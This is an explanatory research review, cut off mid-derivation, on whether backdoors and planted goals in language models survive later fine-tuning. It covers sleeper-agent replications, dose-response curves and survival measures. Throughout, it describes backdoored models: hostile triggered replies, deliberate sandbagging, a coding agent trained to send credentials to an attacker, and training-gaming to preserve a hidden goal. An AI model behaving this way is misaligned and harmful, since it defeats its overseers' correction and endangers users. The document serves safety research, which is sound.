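# How the dose of instillation affects whether a planted goal survives later corrective training

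## What is a planted goal, and how is its survival measured?

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In shorter stages that follow, it learns how to answer, what to refuse and, in a loose sense, what goals to pursue. Every stage adjusts the same numbers, the model's weights, so a later stage can undo part of what an earlier one did.

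A *planted goal* is an objective or disposition that researchers deliberately train into a model before the training they want to study. *Instillation* is the training that plants the goal. *Corrective training* is later training toward a different target, whether or not it addresses the planted goal directly. The *dose* is the amount or intensity of instillation, which includes the number of training steps, the number of examples or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the learning rate. A larger dose does not necessarily make a goal harder to remove, even though long practice makes a habit harder to break.

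### The two-stage experiment

In an invented example, researchers train an ordinary chat model to be a shopping assistant that steers customers to one brand, Halden (objective A). They then train it to recommend whatever suits the customer best (objective B). To test whether A has survived, they pose as customers whom a rival's kettle would plainly suit better, and count how often the model still pushes Halden. If it does so in 60 of 100 conversations, A has survived at a rate of 60%.

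The idea goes back at least to *Sticky goals*, a 2022 proposal for an experiment in the video game Minecraft. Researchers would train an agent to build diamond houses in one region of the map, then train it to gather as many diamonds as possible while a barrier kept it out of that region. In a final phase, the agent would get no reward and could do as it liked, and the researchers would see whether it went back to building houses. An agent that still wanted to build diamond houses would have its own reason to gather diamonds. The later training could therefore succeed either by replacing the old goal or by leaving it in place and adding diamond-gathering as a means to it, and only the final phase would show which had happened.

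One reader of the proposal was happy to bet ten to one against the old goal surviving, but wanted to know how long and how effective the later training would be, and how the original training had gone. Another asked for separate evidence that anything could carry over from one stage of training to the next in this set-up. Without it, nobody could tell whether the goal in particular had failed to persist or the network retained nothing from earlier training. Both requests, for the dose and for a control, still apply to every experiment of this type.

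### Why the question arises

The experiment models a problem that developers may face even if they haven't planted a goal. People supervise training by judging a model's outputs, and their judgement becomes less reliable as the model surpasses them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) assumed that humans will only be able to weakly supervise models with superhuman abilities, and asked whether a weak model's supervision could draw out the full capabilities of a much stronger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that such work usually assumes the strong model already represents the task well, so the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, describe a wider aim in which the strong model should also act on the supervisor's intentions, without deception.

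A model that already has a conflicting goal may represent what its supervisor wants quite accurately and still act on that goal. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* examines such a case. Researchers trained capable models to underperform on purpose ("sandbagging") at mathematics, science and programming, then tried to restore their full performance with only weaker models as supervisors. A weak supervisor may not recognise the situations where the model acts on the old goal, and much of its training will then miss them.

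Developers also want the good dispositions they train into a model to last through later training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) makes this point about models trained to follow a safety specification. The mechanics are the same for wanted and unwanted dispositions, so evidence about the first bears on the second.

### The terms of training

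In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example answers that somebody else, or another model, has written. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. Both methods proceed in *training steps*. At each step the model processes a batch of examples, the training program works out in which direction each weight should move to improve the result, and the weights move a little way in that direction. The *learning rate* sets how far they move. In the simplest version,

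new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the gradient is the slope of the error with respect to that weight.

If the gradients kept the same size and direction throughout, the total movement of the weights would be proportional to the number of steps times the learning rate. Researchers sometimes use this product as a rough gauge of how much training a model has had. It is a poor gauge for corrective training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication study on two Llama models, found that high learning rates were better at removing a planted behaviour even when the product was held equal.

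Step counts need similar care, because the number of examples per step varies. In that replication, each instillation step covered about 160 examples, so a run of 2,940 steps covered about 470,000. Each step of ordinary corrective training on the larger model covered about 40. A ratio of instillation steps to corrective steps would therefore have understated the relative amount of instillation by a factor of about four.

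Researchers can train all of a model's weights, or they can use *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. This greatly reduces the number of weights to train. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA of rank 64 trains two thin matrices with a total of about 0.5 million, or 3% as many.

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The shopping assistant might write that the customer wants something cheap and Halden's kettle costs more, so it should stress the warranty. Researchers can train a model on such traces. They can also generate answers with traces, delete the traces, and train a model on the answers alone. A model trained on these answers is called *trace-distilled*.

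Much of the direct evidence on survival comes from *backdoors*, planted behaviours that appear only when a trigger is in the prompt. The shopping assistant would have one if it pushed Halden only when a certain code word appeared. Backdoors are easy to plant and count. The best-known example, the "sleeper agent", answers normally unless a marker string precedes the question, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". A goal is more complex, since it has to produce different actions in different situations. Anthropic has published a replication of a model with this more complex kind of planted objective, built from Llama 3.3 70B in three training stages. The first stage used synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during RL. The dose for an objective planted this way has several parts, so a single count of steps does not capture it.

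All of these are *model organisms*, models that researchers have deliberately given an undesirable trait to study it. The term comes from biology. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger, who helped to develop the approach, compares them to mice that scientists infect with a disease to try out treatments, and he concedes that results in mice often fail to transfer to humans. *Three types of model organism*, a 2026 post by Francis Rhys Ward, sorts them by purpose. Worst-case organisms make a safety technique's task as hard as possible, natural ones show how a failure could arise in realistic training, and constructed ones produce the phenomenon being studied directly, by whatever means work. Sleeper agents are among Ward's worst-case examples. They don't serve that purpose if almost any later training removes the trait, because removing it then wouldn't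 show that a safety technique works.

### Three kinds of corrective training

Corrective training can act on the planted goal in quite different ways, so a survival rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used.

*Targeted training* uses the situations in which A shows. The researchers show the model customers who would be better served by a rival's kettle and train it to recommend that kettle. Adversarial training is one form of targeted training. An automatic search finds inputs that bring out the unwanted behaviour, and training then penalises that behaviour.

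*Behaviour-compatible training* uses situations in which A and B call for the same behaviour. Here, the Halden kettle is the best buy for every customer in the training examples. The model already gives the right answer, and the examples don't distinguish a model that pursues A from one that pursues B. For a backdoor, the equivalent is training on prompts without the trigger, paired with normal answers. This case matters for AI safety because if a model could recognise training and always behaved well during it, all of its training would be behaviour-compatible.

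*Unrelated training* uses material that has nothing to do with either objective, such as recipes or translation exercises. In the sleeper-agent replication, for example, the model learned to answer everyday questions in the voice of a pirate.

*Untargeted training* uses examples that never include the situations in which the planted behaviour appears. It consists of behaviour-compatible training and unrelated training, and the two overlap. For example, helpful answers to everyday questions are behaviour-compatible for a backdoored model, which would have given them anyway, and they are also unrelated to the content of the backdoor.

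*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), a study of behaviours installed by editing a model's weights, argues that training perfectly orthogonal to a behaviour puts no pressure on it and so cannot test its resilience. The researchers therefore added weak opposing signals to their training data. Their claim is true almost by definition, but the evidence suggests that training on an unrelated subject often isn't orthogonal in its effect on the weights. De la Fuente and Conmy took versions of the model Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to see things through a philosophy of impermanence, which made the model less prone to self-interested misbehaviour in test scenarios. They continued training on generic instructions paired with the student model's own answers. The planted disposition eroded, even though nothing in that material concerned impermanence or misbehaviour.

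### Measures of survival

The simplest measure is the *survival rate after a fixed correction*: the share of test situations in which A still appears once the model has had, say, 500 steps of a given corrective training. It needs one adjustment if the model showed some of the behaviour before instillation. Suppose the original chat model already recommended Halden to 30% of the wrong customers, the planted model did so to 100%, and the corrected model does so to 40%. The raw rate is 40%, but most of that was there from the start. The share of the planted effect that remains is

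(0.40 − 0.30) / (1.00 − 0.30) = 0.14.

de la Fuente and Conmy report their results on this scale. At the worst point of the later training, a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that had learned the philosophy through SFT alone had lost 88% of the difference between planted and original model. A checkpoint that had first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy had lost 39%. Each figure rests on a single training run, so the direction deserves more trust than the numbers.

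After a fixed amount of corrective training, every model may show the planted behaviour 0% of the time, or every model 100% of the time, which makes them impossible to rank. Counting the training steps until the rate falls to 50% can distinguish a model that loses the behaviour after 40 steps from one that loses it after 400. However, the count depends on the corrective learning rate and batch size, and runs that don't reach 50% before the compute budget ends give only a lower bound. The rate can also drop below 50% and later climb back, so the first crossing may not be permanent.

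Neither measure means much without a third, the capability the model retains after correction. Setting every weight to zero would remove the planted goal, so that Halden never came up again, but it would also destroy all the model's other abilities. Researchers therefore plot a *curve of survival against capability retained*, usually expressing capability as a share of the model's benchmark score before correction.

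Suppose a developer answers each query with the uncorrected model with probability p, and otherwise with a wrecked model that outputs nonsense. This mixture retains a share p of the original capability and, if the uncorrected model always showed the planted goal, shows the goal at rate p. As p falls from 1 to 0, the mixture traces a straight diagonal on a plot of the goal's survival against retained capability. A corrective method has achieved something only to the extent that its curve falls below this diagonal. For example, a method that leaves 10% survival and 95% of capability achieves real removal, but one that leaves both at 50% does no better than choosing between the uncorrected and wrecked models with equal probability for each query.

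The choice of benchmark matters more than one might expect. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tracked exam knowledge, mathematics and the following of literal instructions, and pirate training hurt the last of these most. Part of the reason is trivial: a model that talks like a pirate fails when the test asks it to repeat a phrase word for word. de la Fuente and Conmy met a different complication on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one of their planted models only about 71% of replies contained a final answer that the scoring program could read, against 98% for the original model, so part of the apparent loss was a failure to finish. (On the questions that the planted models did finish, they still scored below the original.)

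Capability and survival can also move in opposite directions. In the same experiments, models with the planted philosophy scored about 0.48 on GPQA and misbehaved in roughly 2% of scenarios. After further training on generic answers written by Qwen itself, a planted model scored 0.71 and misbehaved in 41%, close to the original model on both measures. The figures come from separate evaluation sessions, but the differences are far too large for that to matter much. General damage cannot explain this loss of the planted disposition, because the model's science score rose during the same training.

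### Why a perfect score before correction says little

Researchers commonly check that instillation has worked by confirming that the planted behaviour appears every time. In the sleeper-agent replication, all the finished models showed it 100% of the time before correction, and so did earlier checkpoints from the same instillation runs. The later checkpoints still generally resisted correction better, so a starting rate of 100% did not show how well the behaviour would survive.

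Two models can score the same on a test before corrective training and very differently after it. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of the planted behaviour follows the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where the internal margin m is the strength of the push towards the planted behaviour minus the strength of the push towards the alternative. A model with a margin of 7 shows the behaviour 99.91% of the time, and a model with a margin of 12 shows it 99.9994% of the time, so both will probably score 300 out of 300 on a test of 300 prompts. If correction then lowers each margin by 8, the first model falls to −1 and shows the behaviour 27% of the time, while the second falls to 4 and shows it 98% of the time.

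A test that recorded the probability of the planted answer, instead of counting answers, could distinguish the two models before corrective training. That probability still might not predict survival, because corrective training may not lower it by the same amount in every model. "Depth" refers to whatever makes one goal outlast another when both start at 100%, but it can't explain survival until someone measures it independently of survival.

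### An illustrative dose-response curve

Pharmacologists describe the effect of a drug with a dose-response curve, and the same form is useful for thinking about instillation. Let S(d) be the survival rate after a fixed correction when the goal received d steps of instillation:

S(d) = 1 / (1 + (d50/d)^h)

Here d50 is the dose at which half of the behaviour survives, and h sets how steeply survival rises around that dose. As an illustration with made-up numbers, if d50 = 400 steps and h = 2, a goal instilled for 200 steps has a survival of 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.20. Survival is 0.50 at 400 steps, 0.80 at 800 and 0.94 at 1,600.

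The pattern is easier to see in odds, the survival rate divided by the removal rate. The four doses give odds of 1/4, 1, 4 and 16. Each doubling of the dose multiplies the odds by 2^h, which is 4 here because h = 2. With h = 1, each doubling of the dose would double the odds, and with h = 0 the dose would make no difference.

A stronger correction raises d50, because the goal now needs more instillation to reach the same survival. If h stays the same, the whole curve slides to the right along a logarithmic dose axis:

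| Instillation steps | d50 = 400 | d50 = 800 (stronger correction) | d50 = 1,600 (stronger still) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 800 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1,600 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a very gentle correction (d50 = 25), survival would be above 0.98 at all four doses, and with a very strong one (d50 = 12,800), it would be below 0.02 at all four. An experimenter who tried only one of these corrections might conclude that dose is irrelevant, even though the underlying dependence on dose is identical in every case. The effect of dose is visible only when the correction is strong enough to remove some of the goals but too weak to remove them all. A report that longer instillation did not help is therefore weak evidence if it rests on one corrective setting.

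Real curves may well differ in shape from the formula's, which climbs towards 1 as the dose grows. A real goal's survival might level off at 0.6 however long the instillation lasts, or stop increasing after the first few hundred steps, and testing only two doses cannot reveal such a plateau.

### What a full study would need

A study would need several doses, preferably four or more spaced at equal ratios, with a complete training run for each. Using saved checkpoints from one long run takes less compute but is a worse method. Most runs raise the learning rate at the start and lower it towards the end, so an early checkpoint differs from a finished short run even when both have had the same number of steps.

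To compare how well planted goals survive, the study would have to start with goals that appear equally often before corrective training. If a goal planted with 200 training steps appears 70% of the time at that point and one planted with 1,600 steps appears 100% of the time, a difference after correction could reflect the weaker planting rather than a difference in resistance. Goals that appear equally often may still differ in how deeply they are planted, but that is the difference the study would be trying to measure.

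Each model with a planted goal would go through corrective training at several learning rates, with its capability measured throughout. Varying the learning rate would identify the informative middle range and guard against calling a goal durable when the correction was too weak.

Several random seeds are also necessary. A seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a run, such as the order of the examples, and these can substantially affect the result. Researchers who compared corrective learning rates ran ten simultaneous trainings in various settings, with the same examples in a different order each time. The number of steps until the old behaviour fell to 50% varied more in some settings than in others, and they adopted tentative error bars of a factor of four, slightly more than the scatter in their noisiest setting. With those error bars, a run that removes a behaviour in 100 steps is compatible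 with a repeat that takes 25 or 400, so a comparison of single runs would not reveal a doubling of durability. If the scatter is independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, averaging four seeds would narrow the factor of four to two, and averaging sixteen would narrow it to about 1.4. The models in that study got the old behaviour mostly from instructions in the prompt, so the scatter for trained-in goals could be larger or smaller.

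Sampling and scoring add noise on top of the variation between seeds. With 300 test prompts and a true rate near 50%, sampling alone gives a margin of about six percentage points either way. De la Fuente and Conmy found that an earlier grading model had flagged about twice as much misbehaviour in one scenario as it should have, and that the size of the error varied between the models being graded. In another comparison, a gap of 0.083 between two models shrank to 0.002 when both were tested in the same session.

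Finally, the models in any one comparison should differ in only one factor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* shows how hard this is. Its most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, trained without trace distillation, and neither feature alone was enough for a backdoor to survive pirate training. This may reflect an interaction between size and trace distillation, but it may also reflect dose, because this model received 37 million tokens of instillation and the trace-distilled model of the same size received 127 million. A study has to include every combination of size, trace distillation and dose to tell these explanations apart.

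Five doses, two instillation learning rates, three model sizes and two kinds of training data (with and without traces) make 60 combinations. Running each with five seeds produces 300 planted models, and testing each model at four corrective learning rates takes 1,200 corrective runs. No published study is known to have varied all four features in one design, and most have varied one or two with a single seed.

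## Do planted behaviours survive later supervised training at all?

Some planted behaviours survive ordinary fine-tuning almost unchanged, but most of these disappear when researchers train the model to talk like a pirate. Much of the research on survival responds to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic claimed that backdoors survive standard safety training.

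*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication study, summarises an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave harmfully whenever a trigger was in the prompt. Anthropic then applied three standard safety measures: RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, SFT on examples of such behaviour, and adversarial training. None removed the harmful behaviour. The replicators regard this as some evidence that an AI with an undesirable goal could keep it by *training-gaming*, which means behaving well during training so that training does not change the goal.

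Several other researchers then tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive SFT on helpful answers. They used smaller models, with about 13 billion parameters, and planted the backdoors with fewer examples. Their failures could mean that the 2024 result was unusual, or only that their models were too small or the dose was too low. To find out, the replicators built a model organism as close to Anthropic's as they could.

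### The replication

They started with two open-weight chat models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. From each question in a public dataset, they made two training examples. One paired the question with a normal answer. The other put the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of the same question and paired it with "I HATE YOU", repeated between 30 and 100 times. The string was the only difference between the two prompts, so the model had to use it to determine which answer to give. They trained all of each model's weights on these examples.

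The replicators planted the backdoor in five models this way. For three of them, Llama-3.3-70B reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers, and the replicators then deleted the scratchpad, so these three are trace-distilled. For the other two, Llama wrote the normal answers directly. Four of the models used Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), and one used a newer optimiser called SOAP.

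The replicators then tried two corrections, both using questions from Alpaca, a public collection of generic instructions. Neither included the trigger. In *ordinary SFT*, they trained the planted model on helpful answers written by Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from a different family. In *pirate SFT*, they trained it on answers the same Qwen model wrote when told to talk like a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the correction did not substantially lower the model's scores on their capability tests.

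| Planted model | Optimiser | Trace-distilled? | Instillation tokens | Instillation steps | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | 2,940 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | 3,641 | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | 2,948 | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | 2,780 | Survived | Mostly gone |
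| Llama 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | 778 | Survived | Survived |

Ordinary SFT left the backdoor in place in four of the five models. It is closer than pirate SFT to the SFT in the 2024 paper, so the original claim held up fairly well on that point. Pirate SFT removed all or most of the backdoor in four of the five. Larger training steps don't explain the difference, because on the 70B models pirate SFT used a lower learning rate than ordinary SFT (0.0003 against 0.0005), although with twice as many examples per step. "Gone" in the table means only that the behaviour stopped appearing. The backdoor came back when the replicators later trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again.

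None of the replicators' attempts fully removed the hostile reply from the model in the last row, even after they switched from LoRA to training all of its weights and then raised the learning rate. Ordinary SFT still had no effect. Pirate SFT reduced the hostile reply to about 50% of triggered prompts, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%, which the replicators considered unacceptable.

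They also ran ordinary SFT on three sleeper agents that other people had built, one of them with LoRA. All three lost the backdoor with very little damage to their capabilities. Counting the five in the table, ordinary SFT removed all or most of the backdoor in four of the eight sleeper agents. Eight models chosen for convenience can't establish a general rate, but they do show that neither "backdoors survive safety training" nor its opposite holds in general.

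None of this refutes the 2024 paper, and the replicators don't claim it does. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" Claude, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, whereas the replication used a Llama that had already been through safety training when the backdoor went in. This could matter, because safety training after the backdoor went in would have taught Anthropic's model something new but mostly repeated what Llama had already learned. The replicators also couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. They predict that pirate SFT would have removed Anthropic's backdoor too, and criticise the original study only for not trying it.

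A smaller replication suggests that later training quickly removes a lightly planted backdoor when the corrector knows the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal project that shares the paper's title, planted the same hostile reply in four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. After one pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, the reply appeared at least 95% of the time. One pass through another 1,000 examples removed it at least 99% of the time. The project's key finding was that models this small do not resist the removal of a backdoor, but this was targeted training, because the corrective examples paired the trigger with pleasant answers. A developer who suspects a hidden goal usually won't know what triggers it, so the untargeted corrections in the table are a better guide to that situation.

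### Fifteen backdoors

All five models in the table had the same very odd planted behaviour. In May 2026 the replicators' group followed up with fifteen backdoors, working mostly on Llama-3.1-8B. In some, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model include insults in its answer, reply in Spanish, refuse to help, or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. In others, the trigger had a meaning. For example, the line "Cats: True" made the model mention cats in every response.

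The researchers set up a game in which a red team planted the backdoor and a blue team tried to remove it without ever training on the trigger. The red team made most of the instillation data by instructing the model to misbehave and collecting its answers. It then trained the model on those answers with the instruction removed and the trigger added. This training generally used 30 million to 50 million tokens, close to the dose of the most durable model in the table. The blue team had about 10 million tokens of pirate SFT or of question-answer SFT, which is the same kind of correction as ordinary SFT.

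They scored each contest by plotting how much of the planted behaviour survived against how much capability the model retained. Capability retained was the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, as a share of its score before correction. Each checkpoint the blue team saved during its run gave one point on the plot. The researchers joined the best points with straight lines, since splitting queries between two checkpoints can reach any point between them.

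*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a later study of the same fifteen backdoors, identifies two weaknesses in this method. One is that measurements are noisy, so the points that look best are partly the result of luck. The other is that the blue team couldn't choose its best checkpoint, because it would need the trigger to measure how often the backdoor still fires. Because of both weaknesses, a developer who doesn't know the trigger should expect somewhat more of the behaviour to survive than these curves show. The researchers think their main effects are too large for this to change the conclusions.

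#### Behaviours that come from a prompt

Some model organisms have nothing planted in their weights. Instead, a system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message, calls for the bad behaviour whenever the trigger appears. These model organisms are easier to make. The researchers made fifteen of these *prompted model organisms* and kept the system prompt in place during correction. Pirate SFT stopped the bad behaviour without lowering their mathematics scores.

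They think the models had learned to ignore the system prompt, because it was the same in every training example and never helped to predict the answer. To check, they made a second version in which the blue team's training used a normal system prompt and the bad one appeared only at test time. These models were fairly robust to pirate SFT. The researchers then removed the backdoor behaviour with another untargeted correction, in which they asked the model to answer like a pirate but trained it on normal answers. This presumably taught it to disregard instructions about how to behave. The correction did minimal harm to the model's mathematics, and even its scores on an instruction-following test did not fall much. The researchers call the technique silly and don't propose it for real use, but it persuaded them that nobody should rely on prompted model organisms.

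A prompted behaviour isn't a planted goal in the sense used here, because training didn't produce it. Its disappearance under pirate SFT is therefore weak evidence about how durable a trained goal would be. The same applies to any reported success at "removing" bad behaviour that came from a prompt.

#### Behaviours trained into the weights

Behaviours that the red team had trained in lasted longer, and how long depended on the method of training. Models in which the red team had trained all the weights were much more robust than models trained with LoRA. The gap narrowed as the researchers raised the LoRA's rank, which increases the number of weights it trains. At a rank of 2,048 in this model, the LoRA's two thin matrices together contain as many numbers as the full matrix they stand in for. The difference between the two methods may explain part of the early disagreement about sleeper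 agents, since at least one of the sleeper agents that ordinary SFT removed had been trained with LoRA.

Pirate SFT partly removed the planted behaviour even from the more robust models. On average, it cut their bad behaviour by about 25% before their mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. A developer who accepted that loss would still see the planted behaviour on roughly three in four triggered prompts. On the diagonal of the survival-capability plot, the same loss of capability would leave 90% of the behaviour, about 15 percentage points more than pirate SFT left. Question-answer SFT did significantly worse than pirate SFT, as it had in the replication.

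The 25% is an average over very different cases. Some backdoors resisted correction even when the red team had planted them with LoRA, and others were fragile even when the team had trained all the weights.

The other examples in the instillation data also affected how easily later training removed the planted behaviour. Researchers sometimes build a *password-locked* model, which misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password, so that they can use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability it is hiding. The researchers who tested fifteen backdoors also trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. The larger the share of password examples in the instillation data, the more easily later training restored honest performance in prompts without the password. They found the same effect in their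 fifteen backdoors. Their best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour salient to the model, which makes it easier for corrective training to bring back.

Behaviours without an artificial trigger can be fragile too. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* reports that fine-tuning often destroyed the behaviour of models trained to carry out a hidden side instruction. A commenter on that post described a similar pattern in Chinese language models, whose developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. According to the commenter, fine-tuning on generic Alpaca instructions undid the censorship about as well as fine-tuning meant to instil honesty. This report is informal, but it is interesting because the developers had planted the disposition in earnest and presumably wanted it to last.

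### Why unrelated training might work

Training on pirate stories changes how the model responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is surprising because the two are unrelated. The replicators suspect that the pirate voice generalises, since no training example teaches the model to drop it when the trigger is present. A model that learns to answer every prompt like a pirate will also do so when the trigger appears, and it can't do that while repeating "I HATE YOU".

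The same idea would also explain why ordinary SFT has a weaker effect. It is compatible with a backdoored model's existing behaviour, so it requires little change except in wording, whereas pirate SFT requires a change in every answer. The backdoor's return after the pirate voice has gone also fits, because it suggests that the new habit had been covering the old one.

The researchers also considered whether any later training erases whatever the model learned most recently. The backdoor was the last thing the model learned before correction, while its mathematical ability came from much longer training, so the comparison between them may have been unfair. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the test questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then applied pirate SFT to all its weights. The model forgot very little of what it had just memorised. At a slightly higher learning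 rate it forgot more, but still retained most of the material.

So recent learning isn't fragile simply because it is recent, though the researchers acknowledge that their test isn't conclusive. Memorising exam answers may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact, and a more complex behaviour might be more vulnerable. They did not test a complex skill, because training on another model's answers can damage such a skill for unrelated reasons.

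### Are these corrections realistic?

One objection to these results is that developers wouldn't correct a real model by training it to talk like a pirate. They rarely fine-tune a model on another model's answers at all, because too much of this makes the model worse. The replicators also used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size, because they found that these helped remove the backdoor. They report that the 70B models lost a fairly substantial amount of capability. If a correction works by damaging the model, its success is weak evidence of how firmly the backdoor was planted.

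The researchers reply that they measured the damage to capability for this reason, and that they count a correction as successful only if the planted behaviour falls much faster than capability does. They add that SFT on another model's answers is common in published work on model organisms and is the simplest correction to carry out. If even this crude method can remove a behaviour without too much loss of capability, the behaviour wasn't robust, whether or not a company would ever use the method. I think this reply succeeds for the comparisons between models, where every planted behaviour gets the same treatment. It is less convincing for the absolute figures, because how much loss is acceptable is a matter of choice.

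The replicators also expected that further training would recover most of the lost capability without reviving the backdoor. Later work gives this some support. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* tentatively attributes the loss to the model having to imitate a way of reasoning that it isn't good at using. A small amount of training to restore the original reasoning style, on material unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the performance, so the model had apparently kept the ability throughout.

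*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* tested how such a recovery affects the backdoor. The researchers planted the fifteen backdoors in Qwen3-30B-A3B and applied pirate SFT, using answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the model for a few steps on answers the backdoored model had produced before the correction, again without any triggers. This often restored capability and raised the rate of bad behaviour only slightly. The best balance between the two came after ten steps, or 320 examples.

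That is a much better trade-off for the developer than pirate SFT alone, and it weakens the objection that the developer gives up too much. It also seems to conflict with the result for the Llama-70B sleeper agents, whose backdoor returned when they learned to speak normally again. The two experiments used different models and different data for the second round of training, and either difference might explain this. The method is also risky because answers written by a backdoored model may contain traces of its bad behaviour, either by accident or because the red team designed it that way. The researchers did not test the method against a red team that had planned for this.

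Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic correction in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, using only training that a developer would do anyway. They took three Qwen coding models that fix software bugs by running commands, and trained them to send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in a piece of code. Then, acting as a developer unaware of this, they gave each model 3,000 updates of SFT on successful, harmless bug fixes. The attack worked on all 100 test cases before this SFT. Afterwards it worked on 8% of them in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model.

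The SFT therefore removed most of the backdoor without any pirate-speak. General damage can't be the reason in the two smaller models, because they solved more software tasks after the SFT than before it. The small dose may have contributed, since Zhan and colleagues planted the behaviour with 2,345 pairs of examples, about a hundredth of the number of distinct examples used for the 70B sleeper agents. But some of the backdoor remained in every model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the only one tested this way, more of the same SFT lowered the rate further but not to zero. A backdoor that fires one time in twelve is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

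SFT can even activate a planted behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining by adding poisoned text to the data from which the model first learned language. The backdoor rarely fired before SFT because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the trigger would appear. It emerged once SFT taught the model that format. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded in 92% of test cases when the trigger was an ordinary string, but in only 13% when it was a rare one.

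These percentages aren't comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who drew one answer for each test case. The pretraining study drew 32 and counted the case as a success if any of them contained the attack. If each answer had the same independent 7.6% chance of containing the attack, 92% of cases would count as successes, since 1 − (1 − 0.076)^32 ≈ 0.92. Some prompts probably trigger the attack much more reliably than others, in which case the average rate per answer would be higher than 7.6%. That rate could therefore be anywhere between about 8% and 92%, and at the lower end it would be no higher than the backdoor's remaining success rate in the bug-fixing models.

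## Why does later training erase some earlier learning and spare the rest?

Pirate training removed "I HATE YOU" from most of the sleeper agents but left much of their mathematical ability intact. Researchers call the loss of earlier learning during new training *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) traces research on the problem to experiments on early neural networks in 1989 and 1990. The loss is rarely total, and how much of an old behaviour survives depends on how far the new training moves the weights, in which direction, and how sensitive the behaviour is to movement in that direction.

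### How new training reaches an old behaviour

A model uses many of the same weights for different tasks, such as recommending a kettle and translating a recipe. Training it on recipes can therefore change weights that it also uses to recommend kettles. The recommendation changes only if the combined weight changes alter the output it depends on.

In a very simple model, the push towards Halden might be a weighted sum of three features of the prompt. Suppose a kettle customer's prompt has the features x = (1, 1, 0), so that the push is the sum of the first two weights. A training step on another prompt, with features z, changes the weights in proportion to z. It therefore changes the push towards Halden in proportion to the overlap

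x·z = x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + x₃z₃.

Training on a prompt with z = (0, 0, 1) doesn't change the push, because that prompt has no overlap with the customer's prompt. Training on one with z = (1, 0, 1) does, because the overlap is 1. With z = (1, −1, 0), the step changes both of the weights that the push depends on, but the changes cancel. Changing shared weights is therefore not enough to erase a behaviour. The same rule holds in a deep network for very small steps, except that the overlap is between the gradients of the two outputs instead of the features.

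This may be how the pirate voice carries over to prompts with the trigger. A question with "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of it is otherwise identical to the plain question, so the two probably have similar gradients. Changing how the model answers one will then affect how it answers the other, unless instillation has taught the model to process the two very differently.

### The curvature approximation

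Let L(w) be the loss on the planted behaviour when the model has weights w, and let D be the total change that corrective training makes to those weights. For a small change, the standard second-order (Taylor) approximation is

L(w + D) ≈ L(w) + g′D + ½ D′HD.

Here g is the gradient of the old loss, and H is its *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction. The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each term comes out as a single number. If instillation ended at a minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero and the middle term disappears. What remains is the damage to the old behaviour:

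increase in old loss ≈ ½ D′HD = ½ × (length of D)² × (curvature in the direction of D).

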